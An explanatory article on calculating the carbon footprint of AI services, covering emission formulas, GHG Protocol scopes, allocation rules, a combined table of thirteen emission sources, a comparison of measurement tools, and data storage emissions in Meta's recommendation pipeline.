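# The Carbon Emission Sources of an AI Service, from Data Centre to User Device

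## How the carbon footprint of an AI service is calculated

The carbon footprint of an AI service is the total quantity of greenhouse gases emitted by providing and using it. The service might be a chatbot, an image generator, or the software that picks the next video in a feed. Power stations release carbon dioxide when they generate its electricity, and chip factories release other gases that warm the climate far more per kilogram. Analysts convert all these gases into carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Many companies use GHG Protocol's standards for their climate reports, and one of these, the *Product Life Cycle Accounting and Reporting Standard*, requires a product's footprint to cover six gases or groups of gases.

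A carbon footprint covers only effects on the climate, while life cycle assessment (LCA), a standardised method that counts a product's impacts from raw materials to disposal, also covers effects such as water use and toxicity. In *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, a review of measurement methods, Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025) describe the carbon footprint as an LCA simplified to one kind of impact. *Towards a multi-criteria evaluation of the environmental footprint of generative ai services* applies the fuller method to the image generator Stable Diffusion.

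### One request, from the phone and back

When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the phone's battery powers the screen, processor and radio. The radio sends the text to a mobile mast or home router, and the equipment of one or more telecoms companies carries it to the provider's network. There, a web server receives the question and passes it on.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the next stage for Google's Gemini assistant. The data centre's internal network carries the prompt to an AI computer. This computer has a host, with an ordinary processor and memory, connected to trays of accelerators (chips such as GPUs or TPUs that do most of an AI model's computation). The accelerators process the whole prompt, then write the answer one token (roughly a short word or part of one) at a time.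 Smaller models support this work by, for example, classifying and routing prompts. Running trained models to answer a request is called inference. The answer then returns by the same route, and the phone's screen stays lit while the user reads it.

The data centre also uses electricity that no single request causes. Cooling and power conversion run all day, and so do idle machines that the provider reserves for the service in case of a surge in traffic or a failure elsewhere. Arcep (2026), the French telecoms regulator, treats data centres as the main component of generative AI's environmental impact and describes the effects of networks and devices as still uncertain.

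Before a user can send a request, people collect and store data, and engineers train a model on it, usually after trial runs and failed runs that also use electricity. Factories make the accelerators, servers, network equipment and the user's phone, and builders construct the data centre, using a lot of cement. This work is not repeated for each request, so a footprint per request has to divide its emissions among many requests.

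### The formula and a worked example

For one request, the basic calculation is:

emissions = computing energy × PUE × grid carbon intensity + a share of embodied emissions

The terms before the plus sign give the operational emissions, which come from the electricity and fuel that equipment uses while it runs, such as the electricity for one chatbot answer. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of equipment and buildings, for example when a factory etches the chips in an accelerator.

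Computing energy is the average power of the machines multiplied by the time they run. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so multiplying computing energy by PUE adds the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion. Dodge et al. (2022), in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, cite a PUE of 1.10 that Google claimed for its data centres in 2021, against a world average of 1.59. Grid carbon intensity is the grams of CO2e that power stations emit for each kilowatt-hour the grid supplies. It varies by place and hour, and also depends on whether the analyst uses the average for all the grid's power stations or the marginal value, which covers only the generation that responds to extra demand. Dodge et al. prefer the marginal value because they want to know how a decision, such as moving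 a job to another region, would change emissions.

Suppose that one request takes 1 watt-hour (Wh) of computing energy, the PUE is 1.2, and the grid emits 400 g of CO2e per kilowatt-hour (kWh). These round numbers are for illustration and don't describe a real service. The data centre then uses 1.2 Wh, or 0.0012 kWh, for the request, which emits 0.0012 × 400 = 0.48 g of CO2e.

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, now also an international standard, gives a method for calculating the embodied share. It multiplies a machine's total embodied emissions by the fraction of the machine's life and the fraction of its resources that the software reserves. In the specification's example, a device with 1,000 kg of embodied emissions and a four-year life accounts for about 28 g per hour. If a server like that answers 1,000 of the requests above in an hour,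 the embodied share adds about 0.03 g to each, raising the total per request from 0.48 g to 0.51 g.

Hardware accounts for only about 6% of the total here, but that share depends on the grid as well as the server. On a grid that emits 40 g per kilowatt-hour, operational emissions fall to 0.048 g while hardware emissions stay the same, so hardware makes up more than a third of the total.

To account for training, Kim and colleagues suggest dividing its emissions by the number of requests the model will answer over its life. If training emitted 100 tonnes and the model answers a billion requests, each request carries 0.1 g; with ten billion requests, it carries 0.01 g. The number of requests is a forecast, and much of the disagreement over whether training or inference matters more depends on it. The Green Software Foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose* claims that the early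 stages of an AI system often emit far more than inference. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that inference may take more than 90% of the computing over a language model's life. Both can be right, because inference makes up a larger share of the total for a popular chatbot than for a model that few people use.

Every term in these sums is a quantity multiplied by a rate. The *How to Guide (Essential version)* (2026) from WBCSD, a business association that publishes guidance on product footprints, calls the quantity activity data and the rate an emission factor. Activity data are measured quantities, such as the 1.2 Wh above or a number of server-hours, gigabytes or tokens. The emission factor is the CO2e per unit of that quantity, such as 400 g per kilowatt-hour or 28 g per server-hour.

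### Per what, and shared how

A carbon footprint is stated per functional unit, as in 0.51 g per request. The GHG Protocol defines this unit by the amount of service, its duration and its quality. "One prompt" is therefore a rather loose functional unit for a chatbot, since a prompt may produce ten words or ten pages, and "one answer of 400 tokens" is tighter. For a company's internal assistant, one year of service for all staff may be more useful. Papers use the term differently. Elsworth and colleagues apply it to the AI computer they measure, but they state their results per median text prompt, which is the functional unit in the GHG Protocol's sense.

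Allocation is the rule that divides the emissions of shared equipment among its users. Under the Green Software Foundation's rule, a chatbot that reserves a quarter of the server in the example for one hour is assigned a quarter of the 28 g, or 7 g. Dividing by revenue or by the amount of data stored gives different answers. Sometimes there is no meter for a shared process. GHG Protocol describes a clothing manufacturer, TAL Apparel, that had meters on most of its processes but not on packing, which shared a supply with product testing and research. TAL subtracted what it could measure from the factory's total and spread the remainder over all its products. A data-centre operator can do much the same with the electricity used by storage systems and security software that serve every customer.

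A footprint's boundary separates the sources it counts from those it leaves out. Elsworth and colleagues draw theirs around the energy that Google controls in serving prompts, which excludes users' phones and the public internet. Two common boundaries in the GHG Protocol are cradle-to-grave, which runs from raw materials to disposal, and cradle-to-gate, which stops when the product leaves the company that made it. Cradle-to-gate might suit a developer who sells access to a model and doesn't know what customers build with it.

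### Whose emissions, and whose electricity

Besides the footprint of a service, companies calculate their own annual emissions, which the GHG Protocol sorts into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions, such as those from the diesel a data-centre operator burns in its generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity and heat the company buys, including the power for its accelerators. Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products, such as those from manufacturing the servers it buys.

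The scope depends on who is reporting. Gupta, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Carbon*, set out the typical contents of each scope for several kinds of technology company, and Kim and colleagues add the case of a company that rents its computing from a cloud provider:

| Emission | Chip maker | Data-centre operator | Company renting cloud machines for its chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gases from etching the chips | Scope 1 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
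| Electricity for the chip factory | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
| Electricity for the accelerators in use | Scope 3 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |

Each tonne appears in all three companies' accounts, so adding them together would count it three times. The company renting the machines has no Scope 1 or 2 emissions from its chatbot's computing, so if it publishes only those two scopes, its figures leave those emissions out.

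Scope 2 emissions can also be counted in two ways. The location-based method uses the mix of power stations on the local grid, while the market-based method uses the power contracts a company has bought, for instance from a wind farm that may be some distance away. In the worked example, suppose the operator holds wind contracts for three quarters of its electricity and counts the rest at the grid's 400 g. The request still counts as 0.48 g by the location-based method but 0.12 g by the market-based one, although the accelerators do the same work on the same grid.

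Researchers disagree about whether to use market-based emissions. Elsworth and colleagues report them. The Green Software Foundation excludes market-based measures from its scores, reasoning that a developer can cut emissions only by using less energy, less hardware or cleaner power. Dodge and colleagues take the same side, writing that "purchasing clean energy is not the same as consuming clean energy." Market-based figures reflect the energy a company has paid for, but they are a poor guide to where or when to run a job.

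The way electricity is counted can also change which emissions look important. Gupta and colleagues found that after Facebook had bought large amounts of renewable power, its hardware, construction and supply chain accounted for 23 times the emissions of its operations in 2019. Kim and colleagues report that many studies of AI systems find operational emissions to be the larger part. These results do not directly conflict, because the first covers a whole company and the second covers AI workloads, but the counting method probably explains a fair amount of the difference.

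GHG Protocol is revising its Scope 2 standard. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported in July that the group planned a second public consultation later that year and expected to publish the new version in 2027.

### Why the list of sources comes before the arithmetic

An emission source is an activity or piece of equipment in the service that causes greenhouse gas emissions. The inventory lists each source on its own line, with its quantity and emission factor. In the Green Software Foundation's procedure, the first step is to draw the boundary and the fourth is to calculate. The invented request shows why the order matters. Assume 0.6 Wh of its computing energy goes to the accelerators that answer it and 0.4 Wh to host computers and idle machines, and that the user spends a minute at a laptop drawing 30 watts on the same grid.

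| What the calculation counts | Adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators answering the request | 0.24 g | 0.24 g |
| Host computers and idle machines | 0.16 g | 0.40 g |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.08 g | 0.48 g |
| Share of the server's manufacture | 0.03 g | 0.51 g |
| Share of training, over a billion requests | 0.10 g | 0.61 g |
| The user's laptop, for one minute | 0.20 g | 0.81 g |

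A calculation that stops at the first row and one that continues to the last give answers that differ by a factor of more than three, even though the multiplication is correct in both. More accurate meters would not reduce this difference, because it comes from how many rows are included.

Published measurements of the energy an AI model uses per prompt can differ sixfold. Elsworth and colleagues compare two measurements of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, one implying about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour and the other about 3,600. They differ partly because they count different parts of the system's energy use, and partly because they make different assumptions about how the machines run. For example, some benchmarks send prompts one at a time, which leaves an accelerator underused and raises the energy per prompt.

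People often leave emission sources out of a calculation for good practical reasons. Dodge and colleagues counted only the GPU because cloud customers share the processors, memory and storage around it, and nobody could measure one customer's use of them. In a test on a single machine, the GPU drew 187 of 252 watts, so their method misses about a quarter of that machine's electricity use, before counting cooling, and they say their figures are underestimates. Readers can correct for a stated omission much more easily than an unstated one, so the GHG Protocol requires companies to disclose and justify every directly connected process they leave out. Companies may leave out a process only if they can find no data or reasonable substitute for it and can estimate that it is insignificant. The GHG Protocol mentions one percent as a possible rule of thumb for insignificance.

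Standards also differ on what to include. GHG Protocol lets companies omit "non-attributable processes", such as machinery, infrastructure and air conditioning, though it advises including them where relevant. Read literally, these examples cover a data centre's servers and cooling. The Green Software Foundation requires an estimate for the hardware and tells data-centre users to account for cooling. For the invented request, the first standard would permit an answer of 0.40 g and the second would lead to 0.51 g, both excluding training and the laptop.

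## Lists of emission sources, and one combined list

The published lists of emission sources for AI services differ mainly in how they divide a service up. Some cover each piece of equipment from mining to disposal, some cover the model from training to retirement, and one separates the sources a model's developer controls from those its customers control. Each arrangement makes different sources easy to overlook, so it helps to compare the lists before merging them.

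*A Practical Guide to Quantifying Carbon Emissions for Machine Learning researchers* (Ligozat and Luccioni, 2021) gives an early list of emission sources for people who build models. Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues (2021) write in *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* that the guide covers direct emissions more fully than earlier studies, most of which counted only the electricity for computing. Their own paper turns the list into a life cycle assessment.

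### Equipment, from mine to scrapyard

Ligozat and colleagues start from a recommendation by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, on how to assess computing and network equipment. The ITU splits the life of equipment into four stages and marks each activity as mandatory or only recommended:

| Stage | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
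| Raw materials | Extracting and processing them | |
| Production | Making and assembling devices; making support equipment such as cooling units | Manufacturers' support activities; constructing sites for the equipment |
| Use | Running the computing equipment; running the support equipment | Support activities of operators and service providers |
| End of life | Preparing equipment for reuse; storing, dismantling and crushing it | |

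The paper applies these stages to three groups of equipment: terminals (the devices people use directly), networks and data centres. A chatbot's assessment therefore has twelve parts, since phones, mobile masts and servers each go through all four stages. Terminals are not limited to users' phones. In the paper's running example, an AI system controls a building's heating, and the terminals are the smart thermostats and the computers on which engineers developed and trained the system.

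All the emissions of a thermostat that serves only the AI count, from production to disposal. For a shared server, the AI system is assigned a share of the emissions from production and disposal, for instance according to how long its program ran. The server's electricity use has two parts. Dynamic consumption is the extra power the server draws because the program is running, and all of it is assigned to that program. Static consumption is the power the server draws just by being on, and it is split equally among the programs running at the same time. Ligozat and Luccioni included static consumption because "equipment is switched on in part to address the computing needs" of the model.

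In 2021 nobody had good data for all the mandatory boxes. Ligozat and colleagues reported a lack of life cycle assessments for GPUs. This gap was probably significant, because production accounted for around 40% of the equipment's emissions at a French data centre with only ordinary processors, although France's low-carbon electricity raises that share. Data on disposal were worse, because recyclers formally collect only about a fifth of the world's electrical and electronic waste.

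### Emissions from computing and emissions from its use

The ITU stages cover only what Ligozat and colleagues call first-order impacts, which come from making, running and scrapping the equipment. Second-order impacts come from applying AI to something, such as when a building burns less gas because software predicts when its rooms will be empty. Third-order impacts are the changes in behaviour or society that follow. For example, the occupants may turn the heating up because it has become cheaper, or spend the savings on flights.

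For an AI service with an environmental purpose, the paper calculates the combined first- and second-order effect as the difference between two complete assessments:

net effect = LCA(application with AI) − LCA(application without AI)

Suppose heating a building emits 100 tonnes of CO2e a year without AI. With automatic control, the heating emits 90 tonnes, and the sensors and servers add 2. The net effect is 92 − 100 = −8 tonnes. Leaving out the sensors and servers would give −10 tonnes.

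Researchers do forget some emission sources. Ligozat and colleagues reviewed studies cited in a 2019 survey of machine learning for climate problems, mostly from areas the survey had flagged as promising. About half contained no environmental evaluation, and none counted the emissions of the AI service itself. Outside that set, they found a study of heating controls that did count the manufacture and use of the thermostats. It concluded that the thermostats will almost always save more energy than they use, but it left out the computing used to learn when people were at home.

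Second-order impacts can also be harmful. For example, the laser sensor on the roof of a self-driving car adds drag, and a model that helped an airline sell more flights would increase fuel emissions.

An inventory of an AI service's emissions is more useful if it includes only first-order emissions, with any effects of using the service reported separately. A data centre's electricity use is metered, while the saving from using AI in a building depends on an assumption about what would have happened without it. If an analyst subtracts the saving from the data centre's emissions, a generous assumption can cancel out emissions calculated from metered electricity.

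### Phases in a model's life

The review *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, September 2026) divides the life of an AI system into seven phases: hardware manufacturing, infrastructure build, training, fine-tuning, inference, agentic workflow and hardware decommissioning. It sets these phases against five kinds of impact, including energy, carbon, water and materials, and gives each phase's dominant GHG Protocol scope. Infrastructure build includes data centre construction, which the ITU recommends counting but does not require.

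Two of the phases, fine-tuning and agentic workflows, are missing from the ITU's stages. Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a particular task with a smaller set of data. It takes far less energy than the original training, but many companies fine-tune their own versions, so the total may still matter. In an agentic workflow, the model plans, uses tools such as a web browser, and calls itself or other models repeatedly until it finishes a task. Based on published figures rather than their own measurements, Bahi and colleagues estimate that such a task can take ten times the energy of a single answer, or several orders of magnitude more, depending on the number of calls.

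The agentic phase adds few new kinds of equipment. A task that calls a model 40 times uses the same accelerators as a single answer, but for longer, and its web searches run on servers. In an inventory, it is simpler to increase the quantity on the accelerators' line to cover the 40 calls than to add a separate line for agents.

None of the seven phases is for stored data, networks or users' devices. This is probably partly because Bahi and colleagues excluded energy studies that dealt only with phones, sensors or other devices outside the data centre.

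### The Green Software Foundation's two scores

The Green Software Foundation's general method lists eighteen items of supporting infrastructure, including idle machines, backup, logging, testing, spare capacity for failures and end-user devices, but not the data centre building. Analysts must count whatever contributes "significantly" to the software's operation, and in practice they decide for themselves what is significant.

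The Green Software Foundation has since extended the method to AI. According to its *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*, it held workshops with experts from more than 20 organisations in early 2025 and ratified the extension, SCI for AI, that December. It planned to submit the extension to ISO, the international standards body, in the second quarter of 2026.

SCI for AI sorts emission sources by who can reduce them, and the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) lists the sources in each group. The Provider boundary covers project planning, collecting and cleaning data, generating synthetic data, training, evaluation, optimisation, building the model into a product, and retirement. The Consumer boundary covers the machines that run the model, the software that adds machines as traffic grows, monitoring, data management,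 storage, connections to outside tools, and the part of the service that runs on the user's device.

This split suits engineers but is awkward for a reader who wants one figure for the whole service. Consumer scores use units such as grams per token, per image or per second of video. Provider scores use grams per FLOP (one arithmetic operation), per token of training data, or per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). Under the foundation's rules, scores can be added only when they share a unit. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and a Provider score of 1 milligram per parameter would have emitted 100 tonnes during development. Adding that to a score per token requires the same kind of forecast as dividing training emissions among requests. According to *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, methodological choices can change the per-request figure for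 the same training run by a factor of ten.

The foundation also admits that companies calculate and report their own scores, and that nobody has to verify them. It also acknowledges that data on embodied emissions are often unavailable because hardware manufacturers seldom publish life cycle assessments.

### Thirteen sources in one table

Merging these lists gives thirteen sources. For each one, the table shows a quantity to measure, who normally has the measurement, and a common rule for dividing shared emissions.

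| Source | What it is | Activity data | Who holds the data | Sharing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sensors, web crawlers, and the computers that clean and label data | Device-hours, server-hours, gigabytes gathered | Model developer, data suppliers | Among the models and products that use the data |
| Data storage | Drives holding training data, model files, logs and backups | Terabyte-hours, by type of drive | Cloud provider; the customer's bill | By terabytes held |
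| Development and training | Trial runs, failed runs, the final run, fine-tuning, testing | Accelerator-hours or kWh | Model developer | Over the requests the model will answer in its life |
| Accelerators at inference | Chips working on users' requests | kWh, or chip-seconds and tokens | Data-centre operator | By tokens or chip time |
| Host processors and memory | The rest of the AI computer | kWh, or processor-hours and gigabyte-hours | Data-centre operator | In proportion to accelerator time |
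| Idle capacity | Machines on and reserved for the service but not answering requests | Idle machine-hours and idle power | Data-centre operator | Over all requests served in the same period |
| Cooling and power losses | Chillers, fans, power conversion, fuel for backup generators | PUE, litres of diesel | Data-centre operator | In proportion to computing energy |
| Data-centre networking | Switches and cables between machines | kWh of the switches, gigabytes moved | Data-centre operator | By gigabytes or by machine |
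| External networks | Fixed lines, mobile masts and routers between data centre and user | Gigabytes sent, connection time | Telecoms companies | By gigabytes |
| User devices | Phones and laptops, including the developers' own | Minutes of use, power of the device | Users; the service sees session length | By minutes of use |
| Supporting services and maintenance | Web servers, monitoring, security, search tools the model calls, repair visits | Server-hours, spending, distance travelled | Service operator and its suppliers | Per request, or by spending |
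| Hardware manufacture and disposal | Making, transporting and scrapping all the equipment above | Number of devices, emissions per device, years of service | Manufacturers; owners know the service life | By share of life and share of capacity reserved |
| The building | The data centre's structure, with its chillers and power plant | Tonnes of material, floor area, building life | Data-centre owner, construction firms | By building life, then by floor space or power |

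The rows are organised by equipment because meters and invoices are too. A phase such as fine-tuning doesn't need its own row, since it runs on the same kind of accelerators as the rest of training. A full inventory would have to split the hardware manufacture row, because manufacturing data for phones and accelerators come from different companies.

The fourth column is a problem for most people who want to calculate a footprint. A company that runs a chatbot on rented machines can see its storage bill, its machine-hours and how long its users stay connected. It usually can't see the energy use of switches, the spare machines that the cloud provider keeps running for all its customers, or the PUE of a particular building. The Green Software Foundation tells analysts to ask their suppliers for such data and lets them use modelled estimates where the data aren't available.

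Such estimates often come from fixed coefficients. *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions* (Pathania, Bamby and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 21 tools, reports a widely used set called Cloud Jewels, which puts storage at 1.52 Wh per terabyte-hour on solid-state drives and 0.89 Wh on hard disks. At the solid-state rate, storing 100 terabytes for a year takes about 1,330 kWh, or 0.53 tonnes of CO2e on the 400 g grid used earlier. Results from these coefficients are order-of-magnitude estimates. In *CICO2e*, Plewnia and Lichter (2024) consider the factors for memory, storage and network traffic plausibly derived but of unknown accuracy.

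### What the measuring tools count

Many researchers get their footprint figures from a free program or website. These tools estimate energy use by reading power sensors inside the machine or multiplying a chip's rated power by its running time, then multiply the result by a carbon intensity for the grid. They cover only a few rows of the table.

*How to Estimate Carbon Footprint When Training Deep Learning Models?* (Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue, 2023) compared seven such tools. None counted embodied emissions or the emissions of machines that are on but not running a job. In November 2025, Kim and colleagues compared fourteen tools, including the same seven, and only LLMCarbon and EcoLogits counted embodied emissions. The table combines the two reviews for these two tools and the original seven.

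| Tool | Built to estimate | Cooling and power losses | Data transfer | Hardware manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Algorithms | Training | Yes | No | No |
| CodeCarbon | Training, inference | Only for cloud machines | No | No |
| Eco2AI | Training | Only if the user enters a PUE | No | No |
| CarbonTracker | Training | Yes | No | No |
| Experiment Impact Tracker | Training, inference | Yes | No | No |
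| ML CO2 Impact | Training | No | No | No |
| Cumulator | Training | No | Yes | No |
| LLMCarbon | Training, experiments, inference, storage | Yes | No | Yes |
| EcoLogits | Inference | Yes | No | Yes |

LLMCarbon has the widest coverage. It estimates emissions from electricity using the number of arithmetic operations, hardware efficiency, PUE and the grid's carbon intensity, then adds emissions from manufacturing GPUs, processors, memory and solid-state drives. It does not use power readings, and Kim and colleagues warn that tools of this type can overestimate or underestimate because they ignore operating conditions such as idle power.

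Customers of the big cloud companies can also use tools that estimate their emissions. Plewnia and Lichter checked whether twelve tools counted emissions from processors, GPUs, memory, storage and network. Only Cloud Carbon Footprint, an open-source program that reads a customer's usage from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, demonstrably counted storage and network traffic. Pathania and colleagues note that it also counts embodied emissions. The cloud companies' own dashboards cover more than data-centre electricity, but Plewnia and Lichter marked all five components "unknown" for them because the companies do not publish their exact calculations.

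The tools give different results even for the rows they cover. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues trained an image-cleaning model for two hours on a research server with eight GPUs and an external power meter, which recorded 2.10 kWh. Before any adjustment for PUE, CodeCarbon gave 1.69 kWh, Cumulator 0.5 and ML CO2 Impact 4.80. Cumulator assumes a single chip. ML CO2 Impact assumes that its chip runs at full power, and the researchers multiplied its result by eight, but the eight GPUs were on average only 14% busy. CodeCarbon came closest to the meter overall, at 80% to 102% of its reading across three machines and two training jobs. Some of the variation is deliberate, because Eco2AI and Experiment Impact Tracker are designed to measure one program separately from everything else on the machine.

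The missing line for idle power may matter more than any of this. The reviewers left the same server idle for 16 and a half minutes, and it used 204.4 Wh, 73% of the 280.3 Wh that training had used over the same length of time. For a job of under a minute, the share was 84%. The percentage would be smaller on a busier server, because these jobs left most of the GPUs' capacity unused. But this server draws about 745 watts whenever it is switched on and idle. If it ran the two-hour job once a day and stood idle for the other 22 hours, it would use 16.4 kWh while idle, nearly eight times as much as the training, and none of the seven tools would report it.

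### Missing lines, small lines and lines counted twice

The main use of a list is to stop analysts from leaving out sources without saying so. CodeCarbon gives an analyst a single number, with no sign that it excludes storage, spare machines and manufacture. An analyst who has to fill in a thirteen-row list must write "not counted" beside each of these. A list also makes two footprints easier to compare, because the reader can strike out the rows that only one of them includes.

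The combined list gives accelerators and repair visits the same space, so it does not show which sources are large. A source's relative size also depends on the service. Storing 100 terabytes emits 0.53 tonnes a year, which is small beside a training run that emits 100 tonnes, but it uses more than 600 times the electricity of the two-hour job on the research server. The Green Software Foundation cites embodied shares of a data centre's lifetime emissions ranging from around 10% to over 60%, depending on the hardware, how long and how heavily it is used, and the accounting method. A sensible approach is to estimate every row roughly, then focus on measuring the largest.

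A complete list of sources does not guarantee a correct total either. Kim and colleagues report that Google researchers, using measurements from their own data centres, found that earlier estimates of training emissions had been up to 80 times too high. The emission factor can also be wrong. Plewnia and Lichter compared calculations using a country's average carbon intensity for the year with calculations using hourly values. The annual average was off by up to 46% for a 15-day job in France, and by 326% in their worst example.

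Long lists also create a risk of double counting, most often where one meter reading covers several rows. The research server's 280.3 Wh, for example, already includes the 204.4 Wh that it would have drawn while idle. An analyst who enters 280.3 Wh for accelerators and host and adds 204.4 Wh under idle capacity counts the idle draw twice. She can enter the whole reading once, or split it into 204.4 Wh of static and 75.9 Wh of dynamic consumption. Either way, the row for idle capacity should cover only the hours outside the job.

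Mixing allocation rules can cause the same problem. Suppose two programs share that server, one reserving two of its GPUs and the other six. Ligozat and colleagues' equal split gives each program 102.2 Wh of the static consumption, while a split by reserved capacity, as in the Green Software Foundation's rule for embodied emissions, gives them 51.1 and 153.3 Wh. Either rule, applied to both programs, accounts for all 204.4 Wh. But if the small program's owner uses the equal split and the other owner uses reserved capacity, they will report a total of 255.5 Wh, a quarter more than the server's static consumption.

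When a developer uses one model to write synthetic training text for another, the electricity counts as inference for the first model and data collection for the second. It can properly appear in both models' footprints, but adding those footprints to get the developer's total would count it twice.

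## Recommendation services at Meta and Ecosia: data collection and storage

Data collection and data storage are the first two rows of the combined list, and most measuring tools count neither. Recommendation services are a good example of how much this omission matters because they constantly need fresh data. A video feed learns from what people watched yesterday, and a shopping site needs this week's products and prices. Meta runs recommendation services for billions of people, while the search engine Ecosia showed its recommended phones on about 230 searches a day in 2022. Researchers have published a breakdown of energy use by stage for both.

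### Meta's pipeline in 2021

In *Sustainable AI*, Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues (2021) broke down the energy used for RM1, one of Meta's recommendation models. Data accounted for about 31%, experimentation and training 29%, and inference 40%. These shares date from before ChatGPT, when recommendation models used most of Meta's training capacity, and a chatbot's shares could be very different.

*Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (Zhao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes where energy is used in storing and preparing Meta's training data. When Meta's software recommends a post, it logs the facts it used, such as the pages a person likes, and then what the person did. Other programs join the two into a labelled training example and write it to a warehouse of hard disks. In the last stage, called ingestion, a separate group of servers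 reads the examples back during training, decrypts and decompresses them, discards the facts that the job does not need, and converts the rest into arrays of numbers for the accelerators.

The logs are a by-product of running the service, and turning them into examples takes comparatively little power. Reading the examples back for training takes much more. Each eight-GPU training machine needed between 9 and 55 ordinary servers to prepare its data. When a training machine's own CPUs did this work instead, its GPUs spent 56% of their time waiting. For some models, storing and preparing the data took more power than the training GPUs used.

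The datasets for three of Meta's models measured 2.9, 13 and 29 petabytes after compression (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), but Meta needed far more disk space than that. It stored three copies to protect the data if a drive failed, and it kept the datasets in every region where it trained because the connections between regions had little spare capacity. Hard disks are slow at fetching many small pieces, so Meta needed more than eight times the capacity that three copies would fill to read the data fast enough. A typical large training job read only 21% to 37% of the bytes in the portion of the dataset it used, but Meta kept the rest because its engineers might want it for an experiment.

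Wu and colleagues also estimated emissions, but they divided them into offline training, online training and inference, with no category for data. If the estimates leave data out, as these labels suggest, the figure for RM1's operational emissions is much too low, since adding the 31 units of energy used for data to the other 69 raises the total by 45%. Their breakdown of Meta's whole AI fleet also has no category for data, assigning 10% of power capacity to experimentation, 20% to training and 70% to inference. These are shares of capacity rather than energy, so they can't be compared directly with the shares for RM1.

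For the large models the researchers studied, embodied emissions made up about 30% of the total and operational emissions about 70%, by the location-based method. Once they accounted for Meta's purchases of solar and other carbon-free power, manufacturing made up the larger share. The 30% is a rough figure because they used an Apple desktop workstation, with production emissions of 2,000 kg, as a proxy for a GPU server, and assumed half as much for a server without GPUs. A desktop computer has few drives, so the figure is a poor guide to the emissions from making the disks in Meta's warehouse.

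Using less data would save energy at several stages. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which a well-chosen 10% sample of the data was enough to rank competing recommendation algorithms, and the tests ran 5.8 times faster on average. Sampling immediately reduces the energy used for reading data and training, but it reduces storage only if the company deletes the other 90%.

### From stored terabytes to CO2e

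Analysts estimate the energy used to store data by multiplying the terabyte-hours stored by the number of copies and by the energy a drive uses per terabyte-hour. One terabyte-hour is one terabyte kept for one hour. Cloud Carbon Footprint's *Methodology* calculates a drive's energy per terabyte-hour by dividing its power by its capacity. In 2020, the average data-centre hard disk drew 6.5 watts and held 10 terabytes, which gives 0.65 Wh per terabyte-hour. The average flash drive (SSD) drew 6 watts and held 5 terabytes, which gives 1.2 Wh. Both figures are lower than the older Cloud Jewels coefficients.

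The program counts the space a customer has reserved, so a 20-gigabyte volume with 2 gigabytes of files on it counts as 20. It then multiplies by a replication factor, because cloud services automatically keep extra copies. For one petabyte kept in three copies on hard disks for a year, the sum is:

3 × 1,000 TB × 8,760 hours × 0.65 Wh = 17,082 kWh

On flash, the result is 31,536 kWh. Cloud Carbon Footprint then multiplies this by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) and a grid carbon intensity, but it leaves out emissions from manufacturing the drives. It includes embodied emissions only for computing, because there is little public data for anything else.

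Other researchers have estimated the missing part. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, use 5 kg of CO2 per terabyte for hard disks, with a service life of five years. Flash is far more carbon-intensive to make, and the estimates vary widely:

- *EcoServe* (2025), on hardware for AI inference, uses 110 kg per terabyte and cites academic surveys that put it at 160 kg.
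- *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) gives 88.6 kg.
- *Cache Your Prompt When It's Green* (2025), on storing already-processed prompts so that a language model need not process them again, gives up to 480 kg for a 16-terabyte drive, or 30 kg per terabyte.

The table is based on the PUE of 1.2 and the grid carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh from the earlier worked example, and on the assumption that flash drives also last five years.

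| One petabyte, three copies, one year | Hard disk | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the drives | 17,082 kWh | 31,536 kWh |
| Electricity including cooling and power losses | 20,498 kWh | 37,843 kWh |
| Operational emissions | 8.2 t | 15.1 t |
| One year's share of making the drives | 3.0 t | 18 to 96 t |
| Total | 11.2 t | 33 to 111 t |

Leaving out manufacture undercounts emissions by about a quarter for hard disks and, even with the lowest estimate, by more than half for flash.

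The coefficients cover only the drives, not the processors, memory and fans of the servers that hold them. They also assume that an operator buys just enough disks to hold the data. If a company needs eight times that capacity to read fast enough, as Meta did, the 8.2 tonnes becomes about 66. Meta's flash machines handled 3.3 times as many reads per watt as its disk machines but held only 9% as much data per watt, so storing everything on flash would have taken about eleven times the power that the disks needed for capacity alone, compared with eight times for the extra disks. Zhao and colleagues suggest putting only the popular data on flash, since about 40% of the stored bytes or less served 80% of the reading.

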